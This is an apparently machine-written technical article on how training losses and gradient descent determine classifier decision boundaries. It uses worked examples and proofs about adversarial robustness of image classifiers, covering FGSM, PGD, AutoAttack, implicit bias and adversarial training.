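# Where training losses leave the decision boundary, and what that means for robustness at small radii

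## What a training loss counts, and where it leaves the boundary free

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a scanned numeral to a digit, or a small photograph to "truck" or "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes because two classes tie for the highest score.

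Test accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example lies, not on its distance from the boundary. Research on adversarial examples is about that distance. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

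### Balls, margins and benchmark radii

Researchers limit the size of a change with a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of an example. This distance is the radius, ε. The max norm (ℓ∞) measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) by the ordinary length of the change across all pixels. An example's input margin is its distance to the nearest point that the model classifies wrongly. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn against confusing this with the output margin, which is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. The output margin takes one subtraction to compute, while the input margin is intractable to compute for a deep network.

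Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. So researchers attack the model instead: they search each ball for a misclassified point and count the examples for which the search comes up empty. A search can miss things, which makes the count an upper bound. (Certification methods prove that a ball contains no misclassified point and so give a lower bound, often a very loose one.)

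RobustBench is also a public leaderboard, and its fixed radii are the closest the field has to a standard. The table gives its current norm-ball settings and the averages that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports for the listed robust models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps of an 8-bit image.

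| Dataset | Norm | Benchmark radius | Robust models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The *RobustBench* model list, maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained only on unaltered images. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% at radius 8/255. The top robust model on the list scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

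Croce and colleagues took their benchmark radii, including 8/255 for CIFAR-10, from earlier papers, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) say in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that they know of no stated reasons for the customary values. Of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single radius. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so it makes no sense for a classifier's answer to depend on smaller changes. This is a principled argument for a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the CIFAR-10 benchmark radius.

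### Two points on a line

A training loss can leave the position of the decision boundary open, even with only two training points. Suppose the minus example is at −1 on a line and the plus example is at 1, and the classifier predicts minus to the left of a boundary x* and plus to the right. Every x* strictly between −1 and 1 gives zero training error, so a boundary at 0.999 has the same training error as one at 0.

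Standard training minimises the average loss on the examples as they stand:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its label, L for the loss on one example and E for the average over the data. Suppose L only counts errors, and change the rule so that an example counts as an error if any point within ε of it gets the wrong class. The ball around 1 reaches down to 1 − ε and the ball around −1 reaches up to −1 + ε, so the boundary x* must satisfy |x*| ≤ 1 − ε, if a tie at the edge counts as correct. At ε = 0.5 the boundary has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and at ε = 1 it has to be at the midpoint, 0.

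*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into the sum of natural error, the share of unaltered examples that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. With the boundary at x* = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, natural error is zero. Boundary error is one half, because the boundary is 0.1 from the point at 1 and 1.9 from the point at −1. Counting errors on unaltered examples measures only natural error.

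An error count has no useful gradient, so practitioners train networks with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class increases relative to the other scores. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = 1 and a single score f(x), cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). Reducing this loss on points that are already classified correctly does not necessarily move the boundary away from the data.

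The score f(x) = a(x − x*) has slope a and puts the decision boundary at x*. With a = 10 and x* = 0, the points at −1 and 1 both have scores of size 10 on the correct side, and the mean logistic loss is about 0.000045. With a = 100 and x* = 0.9, the point at 1 still has a score of 10, while the point at −1 has a score of −190 and adds almost nothing to the loss. The mean loss halves to about 0.000023, but the input margin of the nearer point falls from 1 to 0.1.

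This happens because the loss depends on the score, which is a times the distance to the boundary, while the input margin is the distance alone. A steeper slope can therefore lower the loss just as a greater distance can. Elsayed and colleagues give a similar first-order formula for deep networks, in which the distance to the boundary between two classes is roughly the difference of their scores divided by the size of that difference's gradient. For the line, the formula is exact and a cancels. Cross-entropy depends on the score difference but has no term for the size of its gradient.

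It would be too strong to conclude that cross-entropy is indifferent to x*. At any fixed slope, the mean loss is smallest at the midpoint. But nothing fixes the slope, and for every x* strictly between −1 and 1 a steep enough a brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the corresponding point for linearly separable data in general: cross-entropy has no minimum there, and growing parameters drive it towards zero. (Which x* gradient descent actually reaches is a further question, since the algorithm changes a and x* together.)

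Small experiments with real networks give similar results. Elsayed and colleagues trained a four-layer network on two-dimensional toy data for 10,000 steps, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss that penalises small input margins. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy, but their boundaries were visibly different. In the toy experiment of *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model* (2023), once every sample was on the correct side, further training with cross-entropy sharpened the boundary but did not move it to a safer position. These experiments show that fitting every training sample can leave the boundary's position undetermined. Because they used data simple enough to plot, they give little evidence of how often this happens with images.

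### The loss at the worst point in the ball

Adversarial training changes what goes into the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum finds the change δ within the ball that increases the loss most, and the outer minimum fits the parameters to the altered examples. On the line, with a positive slope, this change moves the example at 1 to 1 − ε and the example at −1 to −1 + ε. At ε = 0.5, the steep classifier with its boundary at 0.9 now has a mean loss of about 20, compared with about 0.0067 for the classifier with a = 10 and its boundary at 0, reversing their earlier order. With the boundary at 0.9, steepening the slope now increases the loss in proportion to a.

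Even the adversarial loss does not force the boundary to the midpoint, because for any x* strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, the loss approaches zero as the slope steepens.

The one-dimensional example also makes adversarial training look easier than it is. Moving a single threshold from 0.9 to 0 doesn't make the classifier more complicated, but separating whole balls in many dimensions can require a much more complicated boundary than separating their centres. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes predicted one class for every input, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unaltered examples.

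Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training and testing both rely on approximate searches. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For the example at 1 on the line, the FGSM step lands on 1 − ε, which is the worst point. FGSM also finds the worst point for logistic regression in any number of dimensions, where the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Thousands of tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after FGSM at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the loss curves inside the ball, so a single step may miss the worst point.

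Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues usually started it from a random point in the ball. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the ball were the same for all three attacks, so accuracy fell from one attack to the next because the search got better.

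An attack can fail even with many steps, as the two-point example shows. Let a be 10,000 and x* be 0.9. The score at 1 is then 1,000, the loss there is about e to the power −1,000, and a computer rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. FGSM does not move, and neither does PGD if it starts at the example, yet a misclassified point lies just over 0.1 away. This is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although errors are close by. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until they divided the network's scores by a constant. This changed no predictions but let PGD find many more errors.

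Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, the search behind the RobustBench figures. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the examples that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. Because AutoAttack is only a search, it can still miss errors. Bunzel lists one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models at 75.28% under AutoAttack, while RobustBench's model list has it at 73.10%, most likely because that list records the lowest figure any attack has reached. Zhao (2026)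 states the general rule in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

### What one radius implies about another

The ball of radius 0.3 around an example lies inside the ball of radius 0.5 around the same example, so a model with no errors in the larger ball has none in the smaller. Robustness at ε therefore implies robustness at every smaller radius, and true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the radius grows. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well at smaller radii as at the training radius.

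Failure at one radius does not imply failure at a smaller one, because an error in the ball of radius 0.5 may be right next to the example or out at the edge. Suppose 0.5 is the benchmark radius for the two points on the line, and compare a boundary at 0.6 with one at 0.95. With either boundary, the point at −1 is robust and the point at 1 is not, so robust accuracy is 50%. At radius 0.3, both points are robust with the boundary at 0.6, because the nearer one is 0.4 away. With the boundary at 0.95, the point at 1 still fails, as it would at any radius above 0.05.

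The 0.00% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network means that the attack found an error within 8/255 of every test image the network classifies correctly. It doesn't show whether the nearest errors lie at 7/255 or at a tenth of 1/255.

The ranking of two models by robust error can flip when the radius changes. Risse and colleagues drew a toy data set with two boundaries, one smooth and one wiggly, that both separate the classes perfectly. At a radius ε, the wiggly boundary has no robust error and the smooth one has 50%. At 2ε, the smooth boundary still has 50%, but the wiggly one has 100%. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower robust error than the other at every radius in one set and higher robust error at every radius in the other set. They therefore prefer robustness curves, which plot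 robust error against every radius.

All of this holds within a single norm. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the benchmark ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 each include changes that the other excludes. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ ball allows.

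### Three kinds of omission

Standard training computes the loss only at the centre of each ball, which is the training example itself. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training does not specify that the learned function should resist adversarial examples. If the resulting boundary does lie at a distance from the training examples, the cause is something other than the loss, such as the optimiser, the architecture or the data.

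Other losses include only some altered inputs. For a single threshold on a line, checking the point at 1 − ε is enough, because an error anywhere in the ball implies an error there. A network's boundary can be more complicated. For example, a classifier might be correct at 1 and at 0.5 but wrong from 0.7 to 0.8. A loss that checks only 1 and 0.5 records no error, even though the input margin is 0.2. Being correct at a point 0.5 away therefore does not make a classifier robust at radius 0.5. The difference matters most at small radii, because the unchecked points include the near ones.

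The method used to select perturbed training points makes a great difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and tested them with FGSM at the same radius. Error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM points instead reduced the error to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out in the score, so they rarely produce damaging points. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii a network trained on FGSM points can overfit to them and show no robustness against PGD, whereas at smaller radii the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar points.

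The remaining kind of loss covers the ball but penalises something other than error, such as disagreement between the output at an example and the output at altered copies of it. Suppose the penalty is the largest squared difference in score across the ball. For f(x) = a(x − x*) that is (aε)², which doesn't depend on x*, so a boundary at 0.95 incurs the same penalty as one at 0. The penalty may still help indirectly by keeping the slope down, since at a fixed slope cross-entropy is smallest when the boundary is at the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, also compares outputs, but it uses the product f(x)·f(x′), which turns negative as soon as the altered input x′ crosses the boundary. They prove that the largest value of their penalty over the ball, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on boundary error. That guarantee requires the true maximum, but in practice training uses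 the largest value a search finds.

A loss can also allow the model to reject an altered input, or decline to classify it, without penalty. On the line, a model could answer plus from 0.95 upwards, answer minus from −0.95 downwards, and reject everything in between. At radius 0.5 it never gives a wrong answer, but a shift of 0.06 is enough to make it reject the input.

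## Proofs about standard training: where gradient descent puts the boundary

If the loss doesn't determine where the boundary ends up, its position in standard training depends largely on the algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach some zero-error solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. The boundary's final position is easy to calculate for two points on a line.

The score f(x) = wx + b puts the boundary at x* = −b/w. We train it by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. We use the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)), because it is easier to work with than the logistic loss and nearly equals it once both points are well on the correct side. If the score at the point 1 starts at u, it grows to ln(exp(u) + t) after training time t. The size of the negative score at −1 grows by the same formula from its own starting value. Both sizes approach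 ln t, so the difference between them shrinks to zero, and the boundary approaches the midpoint, where a straight line with equal and opposite scores at −1 and 1 crosses zero.

So gradient flow finds the safest boundary here, but it can take a very long time. Starting from a slope of 1 and a boundary at 0.5, it gets within 0.003 of the midpoint by t = 100. The steep classifier from the two-point example has a slope of 100 and a boundary at 0.9, so its scores start at sizes 10 and 190. Its boundary has only moved to 0.75 by t = 1 trillion, and it gets close to the midpoint only as t approaches e^190, a number with 83 digits.

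Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a similar result holds for linear classifiers in general. If a linear score w·x can separate the training data, gradient flow converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which has the shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. As on the line, an example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the slope, which here is the length of w, so the shortest w also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with hidden neurons, the shortest weight vector need not do this.

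### A margin measured in parameters

The neurons in most of these proofs are ReLU neurons, which compute w·x + b and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network adds up the outputs of many such neurons, each with its own output weight v:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Doubling every parameter multiplies N(x) by four and changes no prediction. A network is homogeneous if scaling its parameters always scales its output by a fixed power in this way. For such networks, Lyu and Li and, separately, Ji and Telgarsky proved the theorem on which much of the later work rests. Suppose gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss reaches a loss so low that every training example must be on the correct side. Then the loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point (for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

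minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The problem asks for the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Equivalently, it asks for the largest parameter-space margin, meaning the highest minimum score for parameters of a given size. A KKT point satisfies the constraints and also the equation

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇θ N(xᵢ)

in which no λᵢ is negative and λᵢ is zero for any example whose score is above 1 in size. So only the examples exactly on the margin contribute to the parameters. A KKT point need not be the best solution, or even a local optimum. Vardi compares it to a point where an ordinary function has zero gradient.

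The problem does not involve distances between inputs. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) give a case in which the network with the larger parameter-space margin has the smaller input margin. There are d training examples in d dimensions, each with √d in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and half of them belong to each class. The two networks each have one neuron per example, and both give every example a score with absolute value 1.

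In the network with offsets, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and an offset b of −1. Each example is then a distance of √d/2 from the region where any other neuron switches on. Moving an example by less than this affects only its own neuron and cannot flip the sign of the network's output. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, √d/2 is 27.7.

The network without offsets has weights xⱼ/d and b = 0. Its smaller parameters give it a better parameter-space margin, but every example is at the threshold of all the other neurons. A shift towards the 1,536 examples of the opposite class raises the output of each of their neurons from 0 to 4/d. These outputs add up to 2 and take the score from 1 to −1. The shift has length 2√2, about 2.8, however large d is.

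### One short vector that flips every example

This example compares only two hand-picked networks. The main result of Vardi and colleagues covers every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to when the inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. At that length, a typical coordinate has size about 1. Nearly orthogonal means that the inner product of any two inputs is small compared with d.

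A robust network exists for such data. Suppose no inner product is larger in size than c·d, for some c below 1. Give the network one neuron per example, with

wⱼ = 2xⱼ / (d(1 − c)),  bⱼ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c),  vⱼ = yⱼ

Then wⱼ·x + bⱼ equals 1 at the neuron's own example and is at most −1 at every other. Since wⱼ has length 2/(√d(1 − c)), a shift of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes this value by at most one half. The example's own neuron stays on and the others stay off, so the prediction stands. For d = 3,072 and c = 0.5 the radius is about 6.9, an eighth of the length of the input. (The coordinates here are not pixel values between 0 and 1, so 6.9 is not comparable with the benchmark ℓ2 radius of 0.5.)

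Gradient flow does not find this network. In any KKT point, the equation above makes each neuron's weights a combination of training examples. If a neuron raises the score, its weights contain plus examples with positive coefficients and minus examples with negative ones. If it lowers the score, the signs are reversed. This singles out one direction to attack:

z = η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

which is the sum of the plus examples less the sum of the minus examples, scaled by a small number η.

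Under the theorem's assumptions, every training example has a score of exactly 1 or −1, so subtracting z from a plus example has to lower its score by 2 to reach −1. The shift cannot increase the output of any score-raising neuron, and it increases the input to every score-lowering one. Some score-lowering neurons may start below their thresholds, where a small increase in input has no effect. But the KKT equations limit how far below they can be, so part of the shift is enough to bring them all up to threshold, and the rest lowers the score directly. The rate at which the score then falls has a lower bound, because these same neurons have to give the minus examples a score of −1.

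The vector z is short because its effect is spread over many examples. With m examples, η is of order 1/m, and m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d have a sum of length about √(md). So z has length of order √(d/m), as long as neither class is a vanishing share of the data. If m grows in proportion to d, which is possible even when the examples are exactly orthogonal, the length of z stays bounded while the radius of the robust network grows like √d.

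The same perturbation z, with its sign reversed for negative examples, works on every training example and for every KKT point, at any network width. Vardi and colleagues relate this to two findings about real attacks: a single perturbation can fool a network on many images, and perturbations made for one network often fool another.

The proof's weak point is that it covers only small datasets. It requires m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the size of the largest inner product between two examples. For d = 3,072, that permits 1,024 examples if they are exactly orthogonal. If they are random points on the sphere, inner products of 100 or more are common, and the limit drops to roughly eight. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and images of similar things are far from orthogonal. A variant of the theorem restricts only the examples that lie exactly on the margin, but it is hard to know before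 training how many there will be.

Experiments suggest that this limit comes from the proof technique. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks in up to d = 1,000 dimensions, on as many as d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 when d = 1,000). At least 92% of the examples ended up on the margin, to within 10%, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the network's prediction on all of those. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random and training continued until the loss was below 10^−30, so these networks had been fitting noise for far longer than is usual in practice.

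### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single examples with clusters, so the limit depends on the number of clusters, k, instead of the number of examples. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all examples in a cluster share a label. With somewhat more than k training examples, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly. Yet one vector with length on the order of √(d/k) flips almost all of these classifications, again at any width. A hand-built network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

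A robust classifier is possible on this data. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d. They explain the trained network's lack of robustness by saying that it behaves like a linear classifier whose weights are a signed sum of all the cluster centres. Near any example, such a classifier responds to movement along all k centres, whereas the hand-built network responds to only one.

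In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent with finite steps, starting from very small weights, in a two-layer network with fixed output weights, trained on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. They proved that after a finite number of steps, every score-raising neuron points close to the average of all the plus centres, and every score-lowering neuron close to the average of all the minus centres. The proof requires an impractically large dimension, at least of order k to the power 10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion if the constant is 1, but a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging.

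Li and colleagues then changed only the labels, training the network with cross-entropy to predict the cluster instead of the class, still on unaltered examples alone. Each neuron in the trained network points at a single cluster centre. Adding up the probabilities of the plus clusters and of the minus clusters gives a two-class model that withstands perturbations of order √d. The finer labels do not guarantee this by themselves, since Li and colleagues construct another network that fits the cluster labels with almost zero loss and still fails at order √(d/k). With cluster labels, gradient descent reaches the robust solution instead.

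Robustness at small radii depends on how close the averaged boundary lies to the data. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) calculated this distance for centres of length 1. When the clusters are tight, the averaged classifier withstands any perturbation slightly shorter than 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, and fails at slightly longer ones. A classifier that treats each centre separately withstands almost √2/2, about 0.71. With ten clusters, the averaged classifier's limit is 0.32, so it has almost no errors at radius 0.3 and almost no robust accuracy at radius 0.5. With 100 clusters, the limit is 0.1. The limit cannot reach zero in a fixed dimension, because the centres are orthogonal and there can be no more of them than dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, it is at least 0.018. In this model, standard training therefore leaves the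 boundary at a nonzero distance from the data, though much too close for robustness at large radii.

### A different activation, a different boundary

Min and Vidal also proposed a way to avoid the averaging without changing the loss. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, whose output for an input x and weights w is

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1, so a neuron responds much less to inputs that point in directions other than w.

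That changes the early phase of training, when the weights are still tiny and mostly rotate. Each centre that activates a score-raising neuron pulls the neuron towards itself if the centre's label is plus, and pushes it away if the label is minus. With p = 1 these forces are equally strong, which draws the neuron towards the average. With p = 3 each force is proportional to the squared cosine, so a plus centre at cosine 0.8 pulls four times as hard as one at 0.4. The neuron therefore tends to turn towards the plus centre it was already closest to.

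In 2024 the claim that training reaches these solutions was partly a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half in their setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the pReLU half for Gaussian mixtures, in which each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud around its centre. The centres are √2 apart, and at a radius of √2/2 every classifier must fail on at least the smaller class's share of the data. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered data, approximately picks the nearest centre and is robust at radii close to that limit. It therefore combines maximum accuracy with nearly maximum robustness on these data. When p is above 2, gradient flow provably reaches a classifier that is almost as robust.

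The proof assumes squared loss instead of cross-entropy, equal numbers of training examples from every cluster, very little spread within clusters and a small, balanced starting point. In the 2025 paper's experiments, robustness also depended heavily on the activation. With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, but a ReLU network, a tanh network, a deeper, four-layer network and logistic regression all failed to find a robust classifier.

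These results contradict any general claim that training on unaltered examples must produce a fragile model. Depending on the labels or the activation, such training can put the boundary near the best possible position or √(K/2) times closer to the examples.

### Two neurons, two points and a very long wait

With one cluster per class, K is 2 and 1/√K equals √2/2, so averaging costs nothing. Any remaining shortfall comes from the speed of training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied that case in almost the smallest network possible:

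Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training set is again the minus example at −1 and the plus example at 1, and the loss is exponential. Smorodinsky and colleagues checked every combination of active and inactive neurons and found only one KKT direction, with (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) proportional to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Its decision boundary is at 0, so the input margin is 1, the largest possible. In this network, maximizing the parameter-space margin therefore also maximizes the input margin, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to this direction.

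The difficulty is how slowly it does so. Once both examples are on the correct side, neuron 1 soon becomes inactive at −1 and neuron 2 at 1. From then on, each step of gradient descent with step size η adds the same amount, ½η·exp(−w₁ − b₁), to both w₁ and b₁. The difference w₁ − b₁ therefore never changes again. In neuron 2, w₂ falls and b₂ rises by equal amounts, so w₂ + b₂ never changes either. The boundary is where the two neurons cancel:

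x*(t) = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

As the two scores become equal in size, the numerator settles at (w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂)/2, half the sum of the two frozen quantities, which is zero only by coincidence. The denominator keeps growing, but each step is proportional to the exponential of minus the score, so it grows only like ln t. For almost every starting point, the distance from the boundary to the midpoint therefore shrinks like 1/ln t and no faster. (The straight-line score wx + b has no frozen quantity, which is why its boundary could get near the midpoint so quickly from a moderate start.)

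The table shows one run that starts from w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and both offsets at zero, with η = 0.05. The positions come from the update rules, with the small steps treated as continuous. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for a range of starting points that includes this one, x*(t) is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) once t reaches 7/η, which is 140 steps here.

| Steps | Boundary x* | Proved lower bound on x* | Input margin |
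| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.207 | 0.019 | 0.793 |
| 1 million | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0.895 |
| 1 billion | 0.067 | 0.008 | 0.933 |
| 1 trillion | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.950 |

With zero offsets, the boundary starts at the midpoint, moves about 0.21 away over the first 600 or so training steps, and then begins to return. Reaching a distance of about 0.05 takes a million times as many steps as reaching 0.105, and reaching 0.01 would take around 10^57 steps.

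The rate, which Smorodinsky and colleagues call prohibitively slow, is a problem for anyone who needs the last few per cent of the margin, but it hardly matters at small radii. The input margin in this run never falls below about 0.79, so the network is robust at radius 0.5 throughout. The starting point is not especially lucky either. Of 10,000 runs with a standard random initialisation, 2,368 learned to classify both examples. For about half of those, the numerator settles below 0.38, which puts the boundary within roughly 0.03 of the midpoint after a million steps. Only about a tenth have a numerator of 1 or more. Vardi reports a related result by Shamir that linear classifiers have a large margin on most of the training data long before their direction converges.

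*Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model* argues that cross-entropy sharpens the boundary instead of moving it. Its proof extends the two-point example to networks by shifting the boundary slightly and scaling up the last layer's weights until the loss is lower. The proof doesn't show which boundary gradient descent approaches. In the two-neuron network, sharpening the boundary also moves it. The numerator of x* is nearly constant after the early steps, so the boundary approaches the midpoint only because the denominator, its slope, keeps growing. During an ordinary training run, the boundary can therefore appear not to move.

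*Stationary Point Losses* proposes, as a remedy, a loss with its minimum at a finite score, so that the weights stop growing. This works for a straight-line score, because equal and opposite scores at −1 and 1 force the boundary to 0. But if the loss fixes the two-neuron network's scores at z and −z, the boundary is at (w₁ + w₂)/(w₁ − w₂), which can be anywhere between the two examples. The lemma behind the remedy concerns the midpoint between the two examples' features (the values that enter the last layer), which in a network with hidden neurons need not correspond to the midpoint between the inputs.

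### From small models to image networks

Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, since part of a larger network could show the same slow dynamics. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. The KKT theorem extends to deep homogeneous networks, including convolutional ones. It does not cover residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for image classification, because their skip connections break the scaling rule. In 2022 Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as not well understood. The proofs that KKT points are fragile apply only to two-layer networks.

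For deeper networks, the only evidence is experimental. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small two-layer network on features from a pre-trained ResNet. When they trained it on the two group labels, each neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five classes in one group, whereas training on the ten original labels made each neuron align mostly with a single class. They then trained whole ResNets from scratch on each set of labels and tested them all on the two-group task. The networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD than those trained on two as the ℓ2 radius grew. The same happened on MNIST with digits grouped into odd and even.

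Min and Vidal found that pReLU also made two-layer networks more robust on the odd-and-even task, and that robustness increased with p. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the mechanism in Min and Vidal's proofs cannot explain this gain. They guess that pReLU keeps more distinct patterns in the hidden layer.

Finer labels are not enough to make image classifiers robust, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 was trained on all ten labels. A rough calculation also gives reason to doubt that averaging over a few classes explains the failure. The largest change allowed at this radius is only about 6% of the length of a uniform mid-grey image, whereas an averaged classifier with ten clusters would withstand changes of up to 32% of the length of a cluster centre. To fail at 6%, it would need about 250 mutually orthogonal clusters.

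## Proofs about losses that cover all or most of the ball

A loss computed over the whole ball directly restricts where the boundary can lie, instead of leaving its position to the training algorithm. Most proofs about such losses are about which division of the input space into a plus region and a minus region minimises the loss. The classifier can be any such division, whether or not a network could produce it.

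### Ordinary error plus a perimeter

A Bayes classifier outputs plus where plus examples are denser and minus where minus examples are denser. Where the two densities are equal, either label gives the same error, and Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, name this freedom as a possible source of fragility. Both densities are zero in empty space, so either label is allowed there. For the two examples at −1 and 1, every boundary strictly between them gives a Bayes classifier. So does a boundary at 0 with an extra minus region from 0.7 to 0.8.

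When the loss is an error count, adversarial training minimises robust error, which Zhang and colleagues split into natural error and boundary error. Bungert and colleagues give the same split a geometric form:

adversarial error = ordinary error + ε · Per(A)

Here A is the plus region, and ε · Per(A) is the boundary error. This error is the share of examples in a strip along the boundary, which is roughly ε times the boundary's length times the density of data beside it. Per(A) is therefore a kind of perimeter that gives more weight to stretches of boundary where the data is denser.

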